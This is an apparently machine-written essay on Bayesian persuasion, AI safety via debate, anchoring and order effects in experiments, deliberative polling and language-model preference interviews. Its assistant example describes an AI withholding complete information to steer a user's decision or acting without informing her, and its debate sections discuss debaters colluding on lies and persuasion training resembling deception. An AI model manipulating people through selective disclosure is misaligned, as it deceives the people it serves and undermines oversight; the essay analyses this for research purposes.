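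The prosecutor has to report what he finds, and Kamenica and Gentzkow cite real rules of this kind. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* obliges prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. The result also holds if the prosecutor may withhold findings, as long as he can't fake them and the judge knows which tests he ran. His control over which evidence is produced matters more. If a witness he never looked for comes to court with an alibi for the accused, he has to report that too, and his plan may fail.

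### Stopping short of full information

The woman deciding about her elderly father could meet the same kind of investigator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her values are now settled. She will move him if the chance of a serious fall in the coming year is at least 0.5, and she starts at 0.3. A care home offers families like hers a free assessment that flags every parent who would fall and 3/7 of those who wouldn't, and the home prints these error rates on the leaflet. Then 60% of the families move their parent, although only 30% would if they knew everything. The assessment has this effect without frightening them or changing how much they care about independence.

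Full disclosure removes this advantage. If somebody gives the 60 convicted defendants a perfect test, the 30 innocent ones go free and the 30 guilty ones stay convicted, as if the prosecutor had never run his own test. As with the two tests for a heart condition, the order of the information makes no difference to a Bayesian with fixed values, so a provider can steer such a listener only if the information stops before it is complete. This is probably the best case for relying on full-information preferences.

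But "full" can only mean everything the available tests would reveal. Real people also learn much less than that, and learning more doesn't always bring them closer to the verdict they would reach with full information. Compared with no investigation, the prosecutor's leaves the number of unjust verdicts at 30, but the mistakes are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones. The judge counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the result is no worse by her standard, though it is worse for innocent defendants.

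### Recording a verdict or a probability

Suppose an AI system learns from the judge what should happen to defendants. If it records her verdicts, with 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, the expected record is 0 without an investigation, 0.3 after a complete one and 0.6 after the prosecutor's. If it records her probability of guilt instead, the expected record after the prosecutor's investigation is

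$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$$

After a complete investigation, the average probability is also 0.3 (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1). Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule fixes only this average, so an investigator can produce any spread of probabilities whose average equals the starting one. In Armstrong's terms, learning is riggable if it uses the judge's verdicts but not if it uses her probabilities.

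The choice also changes what an assistant has reason to tell people. Suppose the woman's father should move if he would otherwise fall. Her assistant scores 10 for completing a move if he should move, 1 for arranging good care at home if he should stay, and 0 for doing the wrong one. If the assistant records her decision, it treats that decision as settling whether he should move. If it records the probability she gives to his falling, it uses that probability to choose the option with the higher expected score.

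| What the assistant shows her | Expected score if it records her decision | Expected score if it records her probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| The care home's assessment | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Everything | 3.7 | 3.7 |

An assistant that records decisions does best by showing her only the slanted assessment, while one that records probabilities does best by telling her everything, because better information helps it choose the right action. Changing only what the assistant records therefore brings a substantial improvement.

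The improvement has limits, though. If the time and effort of telling her everything outweighed 0.7 points, the assistant would move her father without telling her anything. It would do this even at a 0.3 probability of a fall, when she would have kept him at home, because its scores make a completed move ten times as valuable as good care at home. Her decision depended on how likely she thought a fall was and how likely it had to be before she would move him. The probability is a belief about the world, but her threshold of 0.5 expresses what she values, and a record of the probability alone leaves that threshold out.

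A designer could try to record both, but Bayes' rule protects only the probability. In the original version of her story, the order in which she heard the testimonies determined the weight she gave to independence, so an assistant could lower the expected record by playing the man's testimony first. Real people may also report probabilities that a skilled persuader can raise or lower.

### Adding a defence attorney

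In court, the defence can investigate too. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney who loses a point for every conviction. On his own, the attorney would investigate nothing and the judge would acquit everyone. When both advocates can investigate, the only stable result is that the judge learns the whole truth.

The prosecutor's test incriminated 60 defendants, half of them guilty. The defence attorney can add a test that proves beyond doubt that one particular defendant is guilty. That leaves 29 guilty people among the other 59, so the judge's probability of guilt for each of them falls from 0.5 to about 0.49. She acquits all 59, and convictions drop from 60 to 1.

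The prosecutor can respond with a test that clears one innocent defendant. Half of the remaining 58 are guilty, so the judge convicts all 58, and the number of convictions rises back to 59. If the attorney then proves another defendant guilty, it falls to 2, and if the prosecutor clears another innocent one, it rises to 58. They can continue until there is nothing left to reveal and the judge has convicted all 30 guilty defendants and acquitted everyone else. In the model both advocates choose their investigations at the same time, but the exchange shows why they can't settle on revealing only part of the truth, since one of them would gain by telling the judge more whenever she is still unsure.

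The argument needs some strong assumptions. Investigations require no resources, and each advocate can run any investigation he likes, including one whose results are correlated with his rival's. Neither advocate has private knowledge that the judge could infer from the investigations he chooses to run. The judge absorbs everything without effort, so an advocate can't hide a good point among many useless ones. An advocate can therefore add to what the judge learns from his rival but can't reduce it.

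In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) find that without such conditions, competition can increase or reduce disclosure. The effect depends on whether each advocate, whatever the others do, can on his own bring about any result more informative than theirs. If only the care home has access to the father's medical records, adding a second adviser may not help much.

Advocates who share an interest may also both withhold information. In another of the 2016 paper's examples, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the court must decide whether the CIA obtained his confession legally or by torture. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence attorney an acquittal, but neither wants terrorist organisations to learn which methods to train against. A number *c* measures how much the attorneys care about this. They reveal everything if *c* is below 4 and nothing if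 it is above 25. At 16, they can leave the judge believing there is a 0.25 probability that the confession was legal, and neither will want to tell her more.

Competing sellers can have a shared interest of this kind. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two firms whose products may each be good or bad. The customer learns for certain from their advertising whether one product is better, because the firms have opposing interests on that question. She may not learn whether both are good or both are bad, because both firms want her to buy something. Two rival care homes could similarly give the woman an excellent comparison of their gardens and nurses while leaving her unsure whether her father would be better off in his own house.

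Opposed interests also don't always give advocates a reason to gather evidence. Suppose the judge sets a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt instead of choosing between conviction and acquittal. The expected fine is then the same whatever anyone investigates, so the advocates have no reason to slant the evidence or to gather any. Recording a probability instead of a verdict could have the same effect on outside advocates who care only about the average recorded probability.

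Competition between advisers can leave the listener worse off. In one constructed example, a listener cares a hundred times more about one question than another. A single adviser would answer the important question and leave the minor one open, because he gains only if she stays unsure about the minor one. Two such advisers can get stuck answering only the minor question. If either withheld his answer, she would still learn it from the other, and once she knows it, neither gains anything by answering the important question.

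Having more advocates usually helps, but slowly. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies rivals who each disclose information only about their own proposal. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many. A laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, provides some evidence for the general tendency. It compared one sender with two who reveal their information publicly, one after the other. The single sender used a noisy test, much as the prosecutor does, and the receiver followed his suggestions. Two senders revealed more in total.

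### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems with a contest of this kind. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which system said the most true and useful things. One system's win is the other's loss. Unlike the attorneys, the systems choose what to argue for and may both give the same answer.

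Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice can't counter this, he wins. They never discuss the beaches or the price of flights. If both debaters are good, each picks the strongest objection available, so one short exchange is evidence about how all the other possible exchanges would have gone.

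In theory, a weak judge can settle very hard questions this way. Suppose Alice claims to know the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰. She also has to say how many of them are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 100 rounds a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate can solve every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time.

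People aren't algorithms, so the proposal rests on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in total. Neither could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest program could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal.

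The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Some of this gain comes from an easier task, because in these debates the judge chose between the two digits the programs had named, rather than among all ten as it did with random pixels. Debate still helped, though much less, when the judge considered all ten digits and the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one lie. Accuracy was then 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

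Order also mattered in this harder version with six pixels, where the honest program won 81.5% of the time when it went second and 67.4% when it went first. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could make their statements at the same time, or hold two debates, one in each order, and let the judge decide who did better overall. With two debates, the judge would have to absorb twice as much and would still hear one of them last.

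They also concede that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but the contest works only if each debater has a reason to expose the other. Without an independent definition of honesty, the two could instead agree on a consistent set of lies.

### People as judges

Whether debate favours the truth depends on the judge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that researchers should find out how good people are at judging before AI systems are good enough to exploit their weaknesses. They suggest experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge. They describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to change her mind when somebody points out the bias may reach better conclusions than she could alone. A judge who enjoys hearing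 her prejudices confirmed would reward debaters for confirming them, so the best strategy would be to mislead her. There may be a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm, though they call this only an intuition.

Language models now argue well enough for researchers to test this directly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers recruited people online with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Some saw a debate between AI systems, while others heard from a single AI consultant.

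| Judges and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All judges, single consultant | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream judges, single consultant | 63.4% | 55.9% |

The final gap between the formats was about 10 percentage points, but almost 2 points of it existed at the start. The single consultant most reduced the accuracy of people with mainstream views, by 7.5 points. It also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right, whereas debate brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. These results roughly fit the attorneys example, but debate fell far short of full revelation, since judges were still wrong about 30% of the time.

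Models that stand in for human judges may benefit less from debate. Irving and colleagues expected that people wouldn't have time to judge every debate, and suggested training a model to predict their judgements. But according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the benefit to people doesn't carry over to weaker models. When Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, acted as judge, its final accuracy didn't differ detectably between debate and a single consultant. A designer who tested a debate system only on such judges could easily miss the second advocate's benefit to people.

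Claude's stated confidence is also a poor candidate for the probability a value learner might record. It fell on average in every condition, by 1.4 to 6.5 points, even where accuracy improved. A Bayesian never expects evidence to lower her confidence in her best answer. For example, the judge in the trial starts out 70% confident in an acquittal. After the prosecutor's investigation, she is 100% confident in her verdict with probability 0.4 and 50% confident with probability 0.6, which still averages 70%. Any more informative investigation would raise the average. So either Claude was overconfident to begin with or it doesn't update by Bayes' rule, and in both cases a designer would have to correct its numbers before using them.

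### Questions without a correct verdict

Researchers could score the COVID-19 judges because each claim was true or false, but nobody can score the woman's decision about her father that way. Her decision depends partly on facts, such as how likely he is to fall and how quickly help would come. The experiments give some reason to think that two opposed advisers would inform her about these facts better than one would. The advisers could also expose each other's misleading claims, but she would still have to decide how much his independence matters.

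The attorneys' competition ends in the truth because a losing advocate can always reveal more, until nothing is left. Once two advocates have brought the woman both testimonies, they have nothing left to reveal, but they can still compete over who speaks last. Irving and colleagues say that debate isn't working if every new statement still swings the judge's view at the end, and that researchers can check for this by asking the judge's opinion during the debate. The woman would fail this check because the weight she gives independence never settles while the testimonies alternate.

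Debate also needs the judge to rank the possible answers consistently. In the holiday example, Alice has a reason to open with the best destination because Bob can beat anything worse. But suppose the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii. Then no destination is best, and Bob wins by naming whichever one beats Alice's. If the question is factual, a circular ranking shows that the judge has made a mistake, and a good debater might find it. But people's values may conflict in this way without anyone having made a mistake.

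Irving and colleagues were unsure whether success at telling cats from dogs in a picture would carry over to complex moral questions, and asked whether debate could persuade people out of mistaken moral sentiments. They suggested testing whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased. This could work for biases that people disown once they notice them, such as favouring a job applicant from their own town. But researchers would have to decide in advance which answers count as biased. To judge whether the woman cares too much about her father's independence, they would need a view about how much she ought to care.

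Irving and Askell in effect treat the right answer as what a person would prefer with full information and without her biases, and they admit it is unclear whether this is well defined for real people. They expect some disagreement to remain even then, and suggest that an AI system could usually wait or choose something acceptable to both sides. A debater might propose the trial month at the care home, for example. After that month, though, the debaters could agree about every fact, and if she had been instructed to reward whichever of them said the most true and useful things, she would still not know which one had won.

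## Experiments on people: first prices, question order and deliberative polls

The woman with the elderly father is invented, but psychologists, economists and political scientists have run experiments in which real people come to the same question in different ways. In the simplest experiments, people say what they would pay for something.

### An arbitrary first price

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates, with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each. A random device decided which of the two answers counted, and students could end up buying a product, so they had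 a reason to answer honestly.

The digits had nothing to do with the products, but students with above-median numbers stated values 57% to 107% higher than the others. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers would pay about $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest, $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and his co-authors call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

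They suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices and no exact value within it. A student whose number ends in 25 might think any price from $5 to $30 reasonable for the ordinary wine, and any price from $10 to $50 reasonable for the better one, so at $25 she might accept or refuse either bottle. If she accepts the ordinary wine at $25, she will say that the better bottle is worth more than $25, because she remembers her first answer and wants the second to be consistent with it.

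Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a person had a preference before anyone asked. Someone who saw only the student's later answers would see her pay more for better wine and refuse prices that are too high, as she would if she had always had a value for each bottle. The economist Gary Becker noted in 1962 that even shoppers who chose at random from what they could afford would buy less of a product when its price rose. In MacIver's example of the bets, a rule forced later answers to agree with the first one, and these students seem to have imposed that rule on themselves.

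### Prices for an unpleasant noise

The students may not have known what owning the keyboard would be like, so a suggested price might have seemed informative. Ariely and colleagues therefore used a high-pitched scream, played through headphones, which people could sample completely. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people, then asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again if they were paid 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times for each length. Each time, a computer drew a random price, and anyone who had asked for less heard the sound and was paid the computer's price.

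People asked for 40 cents on average after the 10-cent question, 60 cents after the 50-cent question, and 44 cents if nobody had suggested a price. All three groups wanted more for longer sounds. The amounts they asked for came no closer together over the nine rounds, although by the end many participants had heard the sound several more times.

Bidding in a market did not remove the effect of the first price either. In another experiment, 53 students bid against one another in groups of six to eight, after a first question that mentioned either 10 cents or a dollar. Bids converged within each group, but on different prices in different groups. The average payment for a sound was 8 cents after the low question and 59 cents after the high one. People who influence one another can therefore agree on a value that came from something arbitrary they all happened to encounter. This is a problem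 for any procedure that treats agreement as a sign of success, including one that simulates people growing up together.

The order of the questions mattered too. In a version with longer sounds and higher payments, 90 students priced three sounds, either from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest.

| Length of sound | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
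| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Students who started with the shortest sound wanted nearly $2 more for every sound than students who started with the longest. The two groups' first prices were fairly similar, considering that the longest sound lasted six times as long as the shortest. The first group then raised its prices as the sounds got longer, while the second lowered its prices as they got shorter.

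Another experiment compared the influence of the first suggested price with that of the most recent one. In it, 44 students heard three different unpleasant sounds, with suggested prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third sound, everybody had seen the same three prices, so a Bayesian who treated them as evidence would have asked for the same amount in either order. The students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and those who had started at 90 asked for 63. The first price thus had more influence than the latest, as the first invitation did for Jonas, whereas the woman's decision about her father depended on the last testimony. The first price's influence did weaken, as the gap between the groups fell from 39 cents for the first sound to 18 for the third.

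These results complicate Armstrong's plan to treat every question as the first of the week, because first answers seem to be the most easily influenced by whatever the question happens to mention. An AI could average the answers over many wordings, as long as the wordings didn't all bias the answers in the same direction.

### What the first question changed

The suggested prices did not affect how students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. In the experiment with three suggested prices, 72% of one group and 64% of the other preferred the sound to having a finger squeezed in a vice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

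Ariely and his co-authors found a similar effect without money, which suggests that people weren't just unsure how to express their dislike of the noise in cents. They asked 59 people to choose between the noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. People whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would later put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those whose first question mentioned three minutes.

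In both cases the first question changed how much of one thing people would trade for another. The weight the woman gives her father's independence is also a trade-off, against his safety, so a first question may change it more easily than her opinion that a fall would be terrible. This is a guess, because she has thought about her father for years, while the students had never considered being paid to listen to a loudspeaker.

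The evidence is also less solid than the original figures suggest. The samples were small, and most participants were students. When the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation in 2012, they found only very weak effects for ordinary products and none for lotteries. An arbitrary number probably does not usually triple what people will pay. But *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

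### Discovering tastes by trying things

On a rival account, people have stable tastes but need experience to discover them. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, describe a shopper, Alice, whose tastes never change. She starts with a guess about how much she likes each fruit and learns exactly how much after one proper bite. Trying a fruit means giving up something else she could have bought, so she tries an unpromising one only if she expects the benefit to her later choices to be greater than what she gives up.

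Suppose, with invented numbers, that bread is worth 65 points to a shopper, and that an unfamiliar fruit is equally likely to be worth anything from 35 to 85. Trying the fruit instead of bread loses her 5 points on average. There is a 40% chance that she likes it better than bread, by 10 points on average, so what she learns is worth an average of 4 points each time she can buy the fruit again. She should try it if she expects two more chances to buy it. If she expects only one, she should buy bread, although she then won't learn whether she prefers the fruit.

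Alice's choices therefore settle eventually, though not always on what she would like best. Her remaining mistakes are mostly about fruits she underrates, because she tries the ones she overrates and corrects her opinion, but never tries many of the ones she underrates. Delaney and his co-authors predict that discovery will be least complete for people who are poor, impatient or averse to risk, and for goods that are expensive, rare or unattractive at first sight.

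They tested the model online with 646 people, who bought bread and imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Only 16% of those with 10 rounds tried every fruit, compared with 50% of those with 20. In both groups, about a third tried everything that looked better than bread but still missed at least one fruit that actually was better. Nearly everyone with 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last round. The 20-round group's estimates were right on average at the start but ended about 2 points too low, while the 10-round group's ended about 3 points too low.

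The experimenters assigned each fruit a value, which the software displayed after a purchase. The results therefore show that people stop exploring too early when there is something to discover, but not whether real tastes also exist beforehand and are discovered by trying things. Even if they are, someone could still steer the woman by giving her a grim first description of care homes, which may ensure that she never visits one.

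### When experience teaches nothing

Experience can also fail to correct mistakes because of how goods are combined. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) study a consumer with fixed tastes who learns from bundles that a provider chooses. Suppose Ben thinks tuna and mayonnaise are each worth 5 to him, when tuna is worth 7 and mayonnaise 3. If his sandwiches always contain equal parts of both, each one is worth the 10 he expected, so he has no reason to change his mind about either ingredient, however many he eats.

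In the model, the consumer revises her estimates whenever a bundle turns out better or worse than she expected:

$$\hat{\beta}_t = \hat{\beta}_{t-1} + \frac{W_{t-1}x_t}{1 + x_t' W_{t-1} x_t}\,\Delta u_t$$

Here *β̂*ₜ lists her estimates of what each good is worth, *x*ₜ lists how much of each good the bundle contains, and Δ*u*ₜ is the surprise. The matrix *W* records how unsure she is about each good and how hard her past experience makes it to separate one good's value from another's. The formula divides the surprise among the goods and can assign part of it to the wrong one.

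Suppose Ben gets a sandwich with two parts tuna to one part mayonnaise. He expects it to be worth 15, but it turns out to be worth 17. If he is as unsure about each ingredient's value as he is about how a given sandwich will turn out, he raises his estimate for tuna by two thirds of a point and his estimate for mayonnaise by one third. His estimate for mayonnaise was already too high, so this increases his error. He could work out both values if he had both kinds of sandwich, because the second contains one more part of tuna and is worth 7 more.

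Della Lena and colleagues prove that the consumer learns her tastes in the long run only if her experiences keep varying in every direction, so that no combination of goods stays untested. She learns fastest from goods she tries one at a time. A provider who knows her mistakes can choose bundles in which they cancel out, as Ben's do in the first sandwich. A provider who doesn't know them can still slow her learning by repeating the combinations she has had most often, much as recommendation systems favour what is already popular. While she is learning, her evaluations may shift with the context, so she can seem to be making up her preferences even though they are fixed.

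### Telling discovery from construction

Both accounts predict that people will choose inconsistently at first and settle down later, so stable choices don't show which account is right. A better test would start with people whose settled choices differ by accident. Each person would then try the things they had missed, separately and more than once. If people have fixed underlying tastes, the choices of those with similar tastes should become more alike. If the early accidents helped create their preferences, the differences should remain.

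The noise experiments come close to this. Everyone heard the sound on its own before naming a price, the kind of experience that would have taught Alice everything, yet the gap remained after nine rounds. This favours construction, at least for prices. A defender of discovery could reply that people had discovered how unpleasant the sound was but had never had a chance to learn what a cent was worth in comparison.

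Experimenters would also have to keep the participants apart, since the bidders in the auctions converged by copying one another. Even then, the experience might change people's tastes rather than reveal them. Someone who dislikes olives at first and loves them after the twentieth has either discovered a liking for olives or acquired one, and the record of what they ate and said would be the same in both cases.

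### How a deliberative poll works

Forming a preference about public policy involves more information than putting a price on a noise. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think if people knew more and had thought more about an issue. This is close to asking for a population's full-information preferences, except that the organisers inform a sample of people instead of imagining the result.

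| Step | What happens | Who makes the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Organisers interview a random sample and invite people to a weekend meeting | The organisers, and then the people who decide whether to come |
| First questionnaire | People rate a list of policies | Whoever lists and words the policies |
| Briefing papers | Participants read the main arguments for and against | The writers, usually with advisers from opposing sides who check the text |
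| Small groups | Participants discuss the issue with a trained moderator | The participants, though the moderator tries to cover every argument in the papers |
| Expert questioning | The groups question a balanced panel | The groups choose the questions, and the organisers choose the experts |
| Second questionnaire | Participants answer the first questions again | The organisers, who decide when the discussion has gone on long enough |

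Many people share these choices, which makes deliberate steering harder than it would be for a single adviser. But opposing sides, like the two rival care homes, may both leave out an argument that neither wants to make. Someone also has to choose the options. Democracy Journal's *Can we deliberate please* describes a poll on democratic reforms. Fishkin and his colleagues asked liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals. The political scientists therefore decided which proposals the participants would consider, though the participants could reject any of them.

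### Two orders in New Haven

*Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports on a deliberative poll that included an experiment on order. The poll took place over a weekend in March 2002, for residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns. Of 1,032 people interviewed, 133 came. They discussed whether the local airport should expand and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses.

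The organisers randomly assigned the participants to sixteen small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. On Sunday everyone discussed both issues again. Participants answered the same questions by telephone beforehand, after the first session and at the end.

Farrar and colleagues scored answers from −1 to 1. On revenue sharing, a positive score means a preference for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control. On the airport, it means a preference for expanding the service over ending it.

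| Issue | Discussed first | Before | After first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Airport | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Revenue sharing | Revenue sharing | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Airport | Airport | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Airport | Revenue sharing | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Discussion had a large effect on opinions about revenue sharing. After the first session, people who had discussed it had moved by 0.31, while those who had discussed the airport had hardly moved. Discussing the airport had less effect, perhaps because people already knew the arguments. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

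The experiment was designed to isolate the effect of the discussions. Farrar and colleagues did not test whether the two orders led to different final opinions, but their figures allow a rough comparison. On revenue sharing, the two halves were about 0.25 apart on Saturday at midday and only 0.02 apart at the end. The order would have mattered a great deal if the organisers had stopped then, but it seems to have mattered much less once everyone had discussed both issues.

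The two halves started from slightly different places, so it is fairer to compare how far each one moved. The difference is 0.10 on revenue sharing (standard error 0.09) and 0.11 on the airport (standard error 0.11), and neither is distinguishable from chance. But the revenue-sharing data are also compatible with an order effect of up to about 0.27, which is large given that the average participant moved by only 0.36 over the whole process. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the standard errors treat participants as independent, but people in the same small group influenced one another.

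It was also a mild test, because the organisers changed only the order of two topics and not the order of the arguments within each topic. An adviser who wanted to steer the woman about her father would be more interested in the order of the arguments.

By the end, people who had started with revenue sharing answered 67% of the factual questions about it correctly, while those who had started with the airport answered 52% correctly. There were only two such questions, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can learn different things from the same programme when its order changes.

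Discussion also made the group's preferences more orderly. If members rank the options differently enough, majority votes can run in a circle, like the preferences of the judge who couldn't choose between Bali, Alaska and Hawaii. This can't happen if the options can be placed on a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. On revenue sharing, the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one such line rose from 52% to 80%. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people may have come to understand the issue in the same way, or just adopted the arrangement that politicians use. The wine prices were coherent too, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

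### A larger poll and what lasted

In 2019 the America in One Room project used the same approach on a national scale, bringing together 523 randomly selected registered voters for several days. Levine, in *the “America in One Room” experiment*, relays the organisers' report that the most polarising proposals generally lost support. Republicans tended to turn against proposals further to the right, and Democrats against those further to the left.

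News or a change in the national mood could have produced such shifts, so the project also surveyed a control group that did not attend. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Lerner, Siu, Bradburn and their co-authors compared the two groups again about a year later and found that participants still voted differently from the control group. They attribute this to greater political engagement. The weekend had a lasting effect, but people can stay engaged while their views on particular policies return to what they were, so the result doesn't establish that the opinions recorded on the last day were permanent. Comparing participants with people who did not attend also can't show whether a different briefing or a different order would have led participants to different opinions.

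### A test with random routes

Researchers can turn the New Haven design into a general test for path-dependence by giving everyone the same material and randomly assigning each person's route through it. They then compare the difference in answers between routes with how much a person's answers vary when nothing new has happened, since people asked the same question twice rarely give exactly the same answer.

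Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 people face the woman's decision. Half hear ten testimonies in favour of staying at home and then ten in favour of moving, and the other half hear the moving testimonies first. At the end, each person reports a weight on independence between 0 and 1. The first group averages 0.44 and the second 0.56, and within each group the standard deviation is 0.20. The gap of 0.12 then has a standard error of

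$$0.20 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{200} + \tfrac{1}{200}} = 0.02$$

The gap is six standard errors, so chance alone would very rarely produce it. To measure how much answers ordinarily vary, the researchers ask everyone again a week later without telling them anything new. If the change from one answer to the next has a standard deviation of 0.14, a single answer has a standard deviation of about 0.14/√2, or 0.10. The table shows how they might interpret this gap and two smaller ones.

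| Gap between routes | In standard errors | Compared with ordinary variation of 0.10 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 6 | Slightly larger | The route matters at least as much as the day on which someone asks |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | Half as large | The route probably matters, but less than the day |
| 0.02 | 1 | A fifth as large | No clear effect of the route |

A gap of 0.12 is enough to change many decisions. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 38% of the first group and 62% of the second would keep their fathers at home. Even the gap of 0.05 could matter to an AI that asks each person many times. Averaging 25 independent answers would reduce the ordinary variation from 0.10 to 0.02, but the effect of the route would stay at 0.05.

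When people answer a second time, they may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would make ordinary variation look too small. A longer delay reduces this problem but gives people more time to learn something new. A delay is also useful because a gap that disappears within a week was probably a passing mood, while one that persists looks more like a difference in values. Researchers should also test what people remember of the material, since otherwise a gap might only mean that one order was easier to follow.

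If people discuss the material in groups, the researchers should assign whole groups to routes and allow for members' influence on one another. With groups of eight and a modest correlation of 0.1 between members, the standard error rises from 0.02 to about 0.026. The gap of 0.12 would still be clear, but the gap of 0.05 would be borderline.

The order of the testimonies could affect people's answers even if the averages were equal, because one order might raise some people's weights and lower others' by the same amount. In Armstrong's terms, comparing averages can show that a process is riggable but can miss that it is influenceable. Comparing the spread of answers would catch some of these cases, but not all, because each person can hear the testimonies for the first time in only one order.

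The result also depends on which routes are compared. Twenty testimonies can come in more than two quintillion orders. A random selection of these would mostly mix the two kinds together, so it would fairly estimate how much order matters when nobody is trying to exploit it. Someone who wanted a particular answer would group the testimonies by kind, as in the example, so a test for steering has to include the routes that person would choose. A weekend meeting can compare only a few routes, but language models that interview people one at a time could try many more.

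## Language models that interview people about their values

A language model can ask each person different questions, follow up on their answers and supply facts during the interview. It can do this with thousands of people at once, far more than a weekend meeting could handle. But a single system makes most of the choices that the organisers, moderators and experts of a deliberative poll divide among themselves. Researchers were building such interviewers by 2023, and the early designs show where these choices arise.

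### Five minutes of questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues proposed generative elicitation, in which a model interviews someone and then predicts their judgements. They used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and told it to ask informative questions that were easy to answer. Depending on the version, it made up cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended ones. After a five-minute interview, the person judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each.

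The experiments involved 388 people and three subjects: which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. For comparison, some participants instead wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and people generally found them no more demanding. The samples were too small to establish that interviews did better on the ethics of stealing bread.

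Interviews can help because people don't think of everything unprompted. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then later accepted one ending in .edu. But a question that raises a new consideration can also steer the person's answer. In one of the bread interviews, GPT-4 asked about the role of "societal systems and structures" in making people feel compelled to steal. The question suggests an explanation for theft while asking for an opinion about it. A question about a baker who can barely pay his rent would have drawn attention to how theft affects the baker instead.

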